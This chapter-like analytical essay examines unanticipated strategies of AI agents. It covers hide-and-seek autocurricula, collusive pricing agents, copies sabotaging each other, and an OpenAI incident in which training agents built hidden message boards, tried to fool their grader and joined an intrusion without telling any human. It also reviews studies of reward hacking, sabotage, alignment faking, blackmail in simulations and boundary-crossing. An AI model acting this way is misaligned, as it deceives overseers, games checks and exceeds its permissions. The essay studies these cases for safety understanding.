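In some simulations, models also act on motives that nobody assigned. Anthropic describes cases in which a model disobeyed its user to protect another model or to steer a human colleague. In earlier simulations, models resorted to blackmail, sometimes after learning that someone planned to replace them. These cases come closer to a desire for continued operation than anything in the real incidents. However, the researchers designed the scenarios to create a conflict between the model and its users, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against the blackmail.

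Narrow persistence explains what the agents were trying to do better than a general drive does. The ROME mining is the one real case that does not fit, and nobody knows why it happened. The settings explain less of the agents' behavior than Mitchell's remark suggests. The gym assistant was working for an ordinary customer. Anthropic also tested models on ordinary software and data work that they could not complete without probing or crossing a simulated boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a concrete attempt to cross the boundary in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, though Mythos 5.1 never did.

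Narrow persistence is also more compatible with Omohundro's argument than it first appears. His chess robot doesn't value power for its own sake either, and acquires resources only because they help it win at chess. The agents in these incidents had a single task that ended within hours or days, so they had little reason to stockpile anything. The fact that they didn't is weak evidence about how an agent would behave if asked to run a business for ten years.

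If the problem is that training rewarded persistence, different training should reduce it. Anthropic had early versions of exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model earns reward only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. It released the one without because employees found it much more usable, a decision it now considers a mistake. Anthropic later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and finished training it with a wider range of such exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

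## Strategies that arise among several agents

Most of the agents described so far worked alone and faced fixed obstacles, such as a locked door or a missing permission. When several agents share an environment, each responds to what the others do, which can produce strategies that never appear when a developer tests one agent by itself.

### Each agent as part of the others' problem

Suppose two cleaning robots share a house, and each earns reward for the dust it collects. The best route for one depends on where the other goes, and the other is working out its own route in the same way. In general, the best policy for agent *i* is

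$$\pi_i^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_i}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_i \mid \pi_i, \pi_{-i}\right]$$

Here *R*<sub>i</sub> is the agent's own reward and π<sub>−i</sub> denotes the other agents' policies. A test of a single agent leaves those policies out or holds them fixed, but in training they keep changing because the other agents are learning too. A policy that was best last week can be poor today, even though the reward and the house are the same.

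Researchers call the resulting series of problems an autocurriculum. In machine learning, a curriculum is a set of training tasks that a person arranges from easy to hard. In an autocurriculum, the agents set the tasks for each other, because whenever one agent finds a good new strategy, its rivals face a new problem. To predict the result, a designer would have to work out the first strategy, the best reply to it, the reply to that, and so on.

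The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that many current methods of monitoring, evaluating and aligning AI do not simply carry over to groups of agents. Its example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers split harmful work into tasks for a system of agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch it. People planned that division of labour, but agents can also divide up work without anyone planning it.

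### Six strategies in a game of hide-and-seek

The standard demonstration of an autocurriculum is a simulated game of hide-and-seek from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a room with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects, and lock them in place so that only their own team could unlock them. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game while the hiders prepared.

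After that, each hider earned 1 point for every step in which no seeker could see any hider, and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers' reward was the reverse. An agent lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area. Agents earned no points for touching a box or a ramp.

The agents went through six strategies, each an answer to the one before:

| Games played so far (approximate) | New strategy |
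|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers bring a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
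| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after the ramps were locked, since this seemed to take away the seekers' only tool, and were surprised when two more followed. Box-riding appeared about 270 million games after ramp-locking, a gap more than twice as long as all the training before ramp-locking. Anyone who had stopped the training at 200 million games would have had good reason to think the agents had finished developing new strategies.

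Agents can ride boxes because of how the designers programmed movement. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and it can do this even when it is not standing on the ground. If it stands on a box, grabs it and pushes itself forward, the box moves too. The designers wrote this rule without foreseeing that it would let agents ride boxes, an example of the gap Turing described between knowing a rule and knowing its consequences.

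Nobody programmed or demonstrated any of the six strategies. But the designers had supplied ramps, boxes and locks, and they report surprise only at the last two strategies, so those are the clearest emergent strategies in the sense used here. The last one, locking every box, also shows why testing the hiders alone would not have helped. It wastes preparation time unless the seekers know how to ride a box, so a tester who matched the hiders against seekers from an earlier stage of training would not have seen why it mattered.

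Reward was a poor guide to these changes. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to counter box-riding, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything. Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. This works when a researcher already has some idea which objects matter.

The agents' progress also depended on how much experience went into each policy update. With the smallest batches that Baker and colleagues tried, the agents never learned to lock the ramps. Fewer stages appeared when the researchers varied the room's layout less. A larger search and a more varied environment produced more unexpected strategies, much as they do with one agent.

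Hiders on the same team also cooperated, often fetching separate boxes for a shared shelter. They divided the labour rather inefficiently, though. When defending against box-riding, teams of two locked only 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three only 36% more.

### Sellers that stop competing

In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, but shops that sell the same product can all profit at their customers' expense.

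In a hypothetical market, two sellers each pay 10 for an item. A hundred customers buy from whichever seller is cheaper, and split evenly if the prices match. At a price of 14, each seller makes 200 per round. If one drops to 13, it takes all the customers and makes 300. Undercutting therefore raises a seller's profit in a single round, and the same reasoning applies at 13 and at 12, so competition should push the price down towards 10.

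Repetition changes this. Suppose the other seller responds to a price cut by selling at cost for the next two rounds and then returning to 14. The seller that undercut makes 300 in the first round and nothing in the next two, when it could have made 600 over the three rounds by staying at 14. That threat makes the high price the profitable choice for both. But neither seller's behaviour makes sense without the other's, so an auditor who studied only one of them would find just a program that reacts to prices.

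Programs can learn to collude by trial and error. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that simple reinforcement-learning algorithms in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they exchanged no messages and nobody had told them to collude. When one algorithm undercut its rival, the rival lowered its own prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

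Sellers built on language models can collude by talking to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which three to eight agents sold goods. All had the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximise its own profit. When they were given a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

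When Anthropic then removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by using the public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, and it may well be, but the matching alone doesn't prove it. Sellers with identical costs who compete as hard as they can will also end up at identical prices, just above cost. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how far above cost the matched prices were, which Anthropic doesn't report. The agreed price floors in the version with a private channel are much better evidence of collusion.

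### Copies that crowd each other and copies that fight

The pricing agents may have found it easy to coordinate because they think alike. When Anthropic assigned 30 copies of a model to build a game together, 18 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. People would have chosen much more varied names.

This similarity can turn a harmless habit into a failure. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. It is reasonable for one agent to keep checking whether there is room for its job, but these agents had no other way to coordinate, and they all set up programs that checked 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

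In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting goals. Each had to rewrite the same program, on a server they shared, in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The experiment imitated a situation Anthropic had seen in real use.

Each agent had an ordinary assignment and would have had no rivals if it had worked alone. On a shared server, the agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out, wrote programs that repeatedly stopped their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as a rival's. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its version report that it was written in another agent's language, so that the other agent's defences would not target it. Nobody had asked for the sabotage, but it served each agent's goal and changed as the rivals' defences changed.

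Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked out the rest or the agents never reached a settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those an agent first won by force and then reversed its victory. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents apologised, cleaned up their sabotage and asked for a human to decide.

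Some Mythos 5 agents resolved their conflict by holding a tournament. They agreed to measure how well the program ran in each language and let the winner keep it. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the losers gave up on what their users had asked for. It is hard to say whether this was a good outcome. The tournament ended the fight without damage, but the three agents decided among themselves a question that belonged to the people who had instructed them.

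### A message board in a package store

The largest known case began with a file that nobody could open. In May 2026, OpenAI was training models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents away from the internet and, in most tasks, from one another. But the sandboxes shared one service, an internal store of software packages that agents could install, and OpenAI had given the agents the same credentials for it.

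On May 12, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It doubted this would work. The next day, other agents looking around the store for their own reasons found notes like this and began adding their own. The notes grew into a message board, which the agents built using credentials OpenAI had issued, without exploiting any vulnerability.

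Agents that can all add files to a shared store can also use it to leave each other messages, but OpenAI had thought of the store only as a source of software. Testing agents one at a time probably wouldn't have revealed this other use. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would think of leaving a note. A developer who watched a few hundred isolated runs would probably see no notes, and a note in an empty store would look like clutter anyway. If 30,000 agents share the store, the chance that at least one leaves a note is about 95%, and the others can then read it without having to think of the idea themselves.

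In early July the agents used the store so heavily that it went down. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team had noticed an agent using the board in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage did not grasp its significance.

Within about a day of the restart, the agents had a new message board. They wrote messages as folder names, which required no more access than installing software. The agent that started the board had spent seven hours on a task before concluding that nobody could solve it as intended, and in its first message it asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

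The rebuilding was in effect an unplanned test of whether the board was a strategy. The engineers changed the obstacle, and the agents found another way to the same result. However, according to OpenAI, the model behind most of the July activity had been in training while the earlier board existed, so the agents were not starting afresh. What one agent tried in May with little chance of success may have become something the model had learned to look for by July.

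Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining the July board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. The participants were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, which numbered at least in the tens of thousands. Between July 11 and 13, about 700 of the participants joined an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to try to find out how their work would be graded.

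### What the agents were trying to do

All of them were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to get a hidden string of text. The board's typical user was stuck on one of the 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved.

Within hours, the agents found a shortcut to the hidden text for any task. They could have submitted that text and passed, because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check whether they had used the intended flaw. But some had read the published description of the test and concluded that the grader would check this. They spent the next several days looking for ways to make a shortcut look like an honest solution, and that search led to the intrusion.

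The board therefore served the specified objective, since it produced answers that would have scored full marks. The intrusion did not serve that objective, but the agents thought it did because they misunderstood the grader. A designer predicting their behaviour from the real reward would have expected them to stop on the first night.

Some of what the agents did would have been impossible for a single agent, however capable. An agent cannot watch the grader work, because the agent's own run ends when it submits. To get around this, agents used the board to persuade others with little budget left to submit early and leave behind a program that would report on the grader. At least one of these reports reached the board, with a small piece of information about how the grader ran.

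METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It also cautions that much of the coordination may have been a distraction. Agents duplicated work, quarrelled over shared tools, and confidently predicted sandbox resets that never happened. One agent with a large budget acted as a manager and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It was looking for a general way to fool the grader but never found one.

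### Why so many joined

OpenAI attributes the board to a combination of causes. Some tasks were impossible, and the models rarely gave up. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to explore its sandbox and end up on the board. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they generalised this to improvised channels when they lacked the tool. In rare cases during training, an agent left a note as a memory aid, and another agent found it and inferred that other agents were present.

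Generalisation is a plausible explanation, but OpenAI presents it only as a belief. A proper test would compare models trained with and without the tool. METR's investigators could not settle the question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the behaviour's origins in training.

They could look at the reasons that agents wrote down. METR had AI agents read the records of 100 participants that joined the intrusion during its busiest hour for recruitment, and label every motive they found:

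| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the model that did the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part. METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Still, the first two motives lead by so much that moderate errors would not change the main finding, which is that most agents joined because they thought it would help with their tasks.

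Helping others ranks lower in the table than the rest of METR's evidence might suggest. Agents usually shared discoveries freely, with no clear benefit to their own task, and METR saw no sign of agents using others' work while contributing nothing. Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt. This is odd because each agent's assigned objective was to solve its own task, and an agent that pursued only that objective would have read the board and kept its discoveries to itself.

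The agents volunteered partly because they often thought they had little to lose. Many had already seen the shortcut answer and believed that the grader would disqualify them for it. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for the group's benefit, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Having little to lose doesn't explain why it preferred helping the others to doing nothing, but a habit of cooperation learned with the official tool would. The sacrifices therefore somewhat support OpenAI's account.

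The board also changed what agents were willing to do. One agent stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its instructions did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on. A third agent wrote that the intrusion was outside the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the intrusion began, more than 90% soon took part.

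Agents also occasionally restrained one another. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first dropped it. A few agents saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and left.

None of them told a person. METR searched all its records and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. One agent noticed an exposed private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but only on the message board.

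## Whether an unanticipated strategy is a bug

The agents at OpenAI built their first message board without breaking into anything, but OpenAI had not wanted them to exchange messages. People could agree on both points and still disagree about whether the board was a bug, because "bug" has two meanings.

### Departures from the specification and from the intent

In the narrow sense, a bug is a defect that makes a system depart from its specification. In the broad sense, it is any defect that makes a system depart from what its designer intended, including a mistake in the specification. If a loose wire makes the cleaning robot's dust sensor read low in a filthy room, the robot has a bug in both senses. If the sensor works but the robot covers it to get a low reading, the robot has a bug only in the broad sense, because the designer specified a low reading but wanted a clean room.

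Engineers who study reliability use a more exact vocabulary. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separate three things that people often lump together as "the bug":

- A failure is an event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
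- A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

Suppose a programmer types the wrong conversion factor into a heating controller. The wrong factor is the fault. The controller then stores a wrong room temperature, which is the error, and the room overheats, which is the failure. The fault is dormant until the controller uses the factor, and many errors never cause a failure.

Avižienis and colleagues define correct service as doing what the system is intended to do, so they recognise two ways for a service to fail. It may not comply with its specification, or the specification may not adequately describe the intended function. A robot that covers its sensor fails in the second way, so their vocabulary supports the broad sense of "bug". Their definition of a fault also requires judgement, because someone has to decide which of several causes to call the fault, and two investigators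 may choose differently.

Turing drew a related distinction in 1950, when he replied to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. A machine that works perfectly can still make an error of conclusion, such as printing a false equation, but only once people attach a meaning to its output. Turing added that we should expect a machine that draws conclusions by induction to get some of them wrong. A trained policy is similar, because it generalises from the episodes that earned reward. The boat that circled in a lagoon to collect points made no error of functioning. Its score was misleading only because the researchers took a high score to mean good racing.

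*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) uses the term "misfunction" for cases where a product does its job but also does something objectionable. One of its examples is a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer. The paper contrasts misfunction with dysfunction, where a product does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect.

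Floridi and colleagues prefer to treat safety as a constraint on how a camera does its job, rather than as part of the job. Defining the job as taking pictures without burning anyone would make every misfunction a dysfunction. They object that a camera should also not produce smoke, distracting noises or foul smells, or interfere with other appliances, and that a job description that tried to include every such harm would always end in "and so on".

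The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list misfunctioned in this sense, because it also did what its user had asked. A robot that hides dirt comes closer to dysfunctioning, because the floor stays dirty. But Floridi and colleagues use "dysfunction" only for an individual item that does worse than others of its type.

They also count a side effect as a misfunction only if it is avoidable. All cars with combustion engines pollute, so their pollution is not a misfunction unless there is a comparable alternative. A gas range that scorches the kitchen floor does misfunction, because other gas ranges don't scorch the floor. By this test, an agent that crosses boundaries to finish its work is more like the range, since Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the simulated boundaries that Mythos 5 often tried to cross.

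### The argument that these strategies are not simply bugs

The argument has three premises:

1. A bug is a local departure from the specification.
2. In many cases of unanticipated strategy, every part of the system meets its specification.
3. Correcting the place that the agent exploited leaves intact the process that found it.

The conclusion is that an unanticipated strategy is not simply a bug. The first two premises are meant to show that many such strategies involve no bug. The premise about the process is a separate reason that would apply even when an agent did exploit a bug, because fixing that bug would not change how the agent came to look for things to exploit.

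Ordinary usage allows the broad sense of "bug", and anyone who uses the word that way will reject the definition in the first premise. They would say that the boat race had a requirements bug, meaning the programmers correctly built the wrong thing. Software engineers have long dealt with such bugs, and may see no need for a new category just because a program learned its behaviour.

The word "local" is also doubtful. Floridi and colleagues describe a 2008 update to the online game *EVE Online* that used a file with the same name as one that the operating system needs to start the computer. Several thousand computers would no longer start. The name caused trouble only when both programs were on the same machine, but most people would readily call this a bug.

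So the first premise is a choice of definition, and critics can choose a different one. But the choice affects what people expect. When engineers report a bug, listeners usually expect someone to find the mistake and correct it, while the broad sense of "bug" also covers mistakes that nobody knows how to correct, such as a reward for something that no instrument can measure.

Not every unanticipated strategy is a bug, even under the broad definition. AlphaGo's move 37, for example, did not depart from anything its designers had written or wanted. The dispute is about whether unwelcome strategies are bugs.

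### Five cases sorted by three questions

We can test the second premise by asking whether the code, including the settings people chose for it, met its specification, whether the specification matched the intent, and whether the environment behaved as the designers assumed.

| Case | Did the code meet its specification? | Did the specification meet the intent? | Did the environment behave as assumed? | Result |
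|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No bug |
| Boat circling in CoastRunners | Yes | No | No | Bug in the broad sense only |
| Creatures exploiting faulty simulated physics | No | Mostly | No | Plain bug |
| First message board, May 2026 | Yes, part by part | No | No | Depends on where the system ends |
| Test network with accidental internet access | No | Yes | No | Plain bug |

Two of the five involve plain bugs. Some of Karl Sims's creatures swam or jumped by exploiting errors in the simulator's physics, and the test network had internet access it was not supposed to have. People can find mistakes like these by checking, and we don't need the idea of emergence to explain them.

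However, the openings only partly explain what the agents did. For example, the network error let Claude Opus 4.7 reach a real company, but Anthropic also blamed faults in the model for what it did there.

The boat race is the clearest support for the premise that every part can meet its specification. The game awarded points as programmed and the training procedure raised the score as it was supposed to, so the only mistake was the choice of reward.

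The message board is harder to classify. The package store met its own specification, which was to serve software and accept files from users with credentials. But OpenAI describes the research environment as providing isolated containers for each run, and by that requirement the environment failed even though the store did not. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this because they treat each component as a system in its own right. A system can therefore fail its specification even when every part meets its own, so the second premise proves less than it seems to.

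The agents soon exploited ordinary software bugs as well. By May 26, they were using a flaw in the store's software to reach the internet, and in late June they used another, previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights. Calling the whole episode either emergent or a bug combines events that need different explanations.

In all four unwelcome cases, the designers had assumed something false about the environment. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind argued in 2020 that even when an agent exploits a simulator bug, the underlying problem is a false assumption. Their example was a traffic system whose designers assume, perhaps without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security flaws. Their argument seems right, and it explains why simulator bugs are relevant to agents in the real world. It also places the fault with people. But it is of limited use to designers,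 who cannot easily correct an assumption they haven't noticed.

### Repairing the opening and changing the agent

Sims only had to correct the simulator and the test. He could leave the evolutionary process that had found the loopholes unchanged, because a new run can start with random creatures that inherit nothing from those that exploited them.

Language models are different because developers train one network on many tasks, and what it learns on one can affect what it does on others. If a flawed task teaches a model to look for ways around the grader, correcting that task later may not remove the habit. So the third premise is trivial if "the process" means only the training algorithm, but it becomes important if models learn a general disposition to exploit loopholes and apply it to new tasks.

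MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to make programming tests pass without solving the problem. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, selected because these tricks would work on them. The model learned to cheat, as expected.

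It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

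The researchers then told the model in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The tasks had the same flaws and rewards as before, so the wider misbehaviour also depended on what the model learned about cheating, for example whether cheating was a permitted exercise or a way of defying its developers.

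This is fairly strong evidence that a model can carry a disposition from flawed tasks into other settings. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens by accident, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks would work. The cheating was also not an emergent strategy in the sense used here, since the documents had taught it. The reframing isn't a complete remedy, as a later paper on reward-seeking notes that it can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

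The disposition may also be narrower than these results suggest. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Hacker-Opus, the later Anthropic model that attacked other systems in simulations after training on hackable environments. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or interest in reward beyond the current episode. In both models, however, cheating during training affected behaviour outside the tasks that rewarded it.

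Evidence from ordinary training is less controlled. When OpenAI reviewed the runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident, it found that cheating had increased during training. Most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In a more elaborate case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it was allowed to test but not to see. It gained access to the original and copied it exactly, and the reward reinforced this.

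OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It also points out that people can want an intelligent agent to take shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate reward hacks from useful shortcuts in training. A programmer who finds a ready-made solution in a project's history, for example, often saves the team a day's work.

A model may cheat more often because it has become more focused on its grader, or only because it has become better at finding answers of every kind, including forbidden ones. To separate these explanations, researchers need to change the model's information about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

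### An experiment on what models believe about their graders

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model whose goal is to please its grader acts the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

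They therefore made two copies of each model and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other's, these preferences were reversed. The documents described these preferences but not how AI models behave, so the models could not simply imitate an example.

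The researchers conveyed the grader's preferences through documents because a model that reads about them in its prompt may suspect a test. They gave another party conflicting preferences because, in early experiments, a model taught only what one party wanted often inferred that other parties wanted it too. A shift toward the grader's preference could then have been an attempt to please the user.

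In one task, each copy had promised a supervisor to be honest and had to break the promise to finish its work. The measure of interest is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards completion}) - P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards honesty})$$

The version from late in training had rates of 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 percentage points. The version from early in training had rates of 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The late version's honesty evidently depended much more on whether it thought the grader would reward honesty.

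Højmark and colleagues also tested matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models followed the grader's preference more often as training went on. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, the models' tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later models were just more responsive to whatever they had read.

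For a more direct test of the effect of cheating, they then used an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The original version shifted its behaviour toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to exploit its rewards shifted by 86 points.

These findings apply to the coding environments that Højmark and colleagues tested, and the o3 versions were not the ones people used, so the effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after similar reinforcement learning, and the effect did not replicate. One course project cannot overturn the o3 result, which concerned a different model and training run, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models care about their graders.

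### Why training might favour a general habit

As training tasks become more varied, the habit of working out what the grader checks gains an advantage over tricks that work on only one task, because the habit can be useful on almost any task. Suppose a developer divides 100,000 training attempts evenly among ten tasks. A trick that works on only one of them has 10,000 chances to earn reward, but it would have only 100 if the same attempts were spread over 1,000 tasks. The general habit has up to 100,000 chances in both cases.

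Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a mathematical framework for pressures of this kind, describing which features of training make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

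Developers usually get rid of a narrow trick by adding tasks on which it fails. If this prediction is right, adding such tasks could replace many narrow tricks with one broad one. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that a model which correctly guesses what its grader wants will score as well as one with the intended aim, so training would not favor the model with the intended aim.

The habit may also not show up in performance scores. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models in four controlled environments learned shortcuts, such as overstating how likely their answers were to be correct. In some cases the shortcut became more common while the normal performance score stayed the same or improved. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove.

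But training can also spread good conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. They found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and the improvements persisted when people tried to undermine them. The experiment with the reworded prompt also supports this idea, since changing one line changed most of what the model learned from cheating.

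The third premise is therefore true of at least some models, since repairing a grader or a server does not repair the model. Developers can also act on the model's disposition, but they have to change the training to do so.

A defender of the word "bug" can give a good answer to this using the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, who include faults that arise during development and call a fault dormant while it causes no error. A learned tendency to cheat fits that description well, since it stays dormant while the honest route is the easiest one and becomes active when the agent gets stuck or notices a flaw in the grader. They define a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets something outside do harm, which covers the flaw that the agent exploits. An incident can therefore involve two faults, one in the agent and one in its surroundings.

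This seems the best way to settle the dispute over the word "bug". Unwelcome strategies are bugs in the broad sense, and some also depend on bugs in the narrow sense. The argument does refute the more specific claim that the bug is always a single mistake at the point the agent exploited, and that fixing it solves the problem.

### Who is responsible

Floridi and colleagues hold that, strictly speaking, software hardly malfunctions. They imagine a programmer who means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them. Every copy adds correctly, so no copy is malfunctioning. The mistake is in the design, and only the designer is responsible for it. By the same reasoning, a neural network that covers a dust sensor is doing what its weights determine, and the people who produced the weights are responsible.

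de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, object that blaming every such failure on design errors presupposes two things. They call the first "complete control", the idea that engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. They call the second "self-containedness", the idea that software is a self-contained unit. They consider both untenable. Software has become too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably, and creating and running it now involves many people and processes. A product can therefore perform badly without a hardware failure or a design error.

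They were writing about software in general, but the point about control applies even more strongly to trained agents. The developers choose the tasks, the grader and the amount of training, but not the steps the agents take. The message board also depended on another company's package store, on tasks that could not be done, and on many agents running at once. Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), a short summary of the paper, says there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

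Incomplete control does not remove responsibility, however. A farmer who burns stubble on a windy day cannot control where the sparks land, but chose to light the fire that day. Similarly, developers choose to train an agent by a search they can't predict, and they decide what the agent can access during training. They may be less to blame for a particular exploit than a programmer is for typing a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign, but they have more reason to take precautions against exploits in general.

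The word "emergent" can obscure whether anyone could have foreseen a strategy. Ronald and colleagues complained that researchers used the word carelessly, but a company has an additional incentive to use it, because it suggests that nobody could have known. To judge whether that is true, we have to ask what people knew at each stage and what they could easily have checked.

The network's accidental internet access reflects poorly on its operators. They could have checked before the test whether the test machine could reach the internet, without predicting the agent's strategy.

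The message board is a more mixed case, because the first note was hard to foresee but some of the conditions for it were not. On May 8, four days before the note, an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way to complete it and tried to compromise the package store. Security engineers also have an old rule, least privilege, that users should get only the access their work requires. Applying it strictly would probably have prevented the May board, because agents that needed only to install software did not need to leave files for others. It might not have stopped the July board, whose messages needed no more access than installing software.

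OpenAI knew about the agents' message board by late June, so it was no longer unanticipated. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual network activity, and staff traced it to a test whose agents were using the package store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The intrusion into Hugging Face began two weeks later.

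## Why a specification cannot list every unwanted strategy

When developers discover an exploit, they usually forbid it. After the package store went down in July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new research jobs and restricted what agents could ask the store to do. Despite these changes, the agents soon had a new message board. OpenAI could have forbidden that too, and then whatever the agents tried next. Whether such a list ever ends depends on what else the agent can do and how closely its reward tracks what people want.

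### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If *J* is the total reward that a policy earns on average, this means that there are two policies, π and π′, with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

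Suppose the cleaning robot can choose from three policies. The proxy is its score from the dust sensor, and the true reward is the score the designer would give after looking around the room.

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the room | 8 | 8 |
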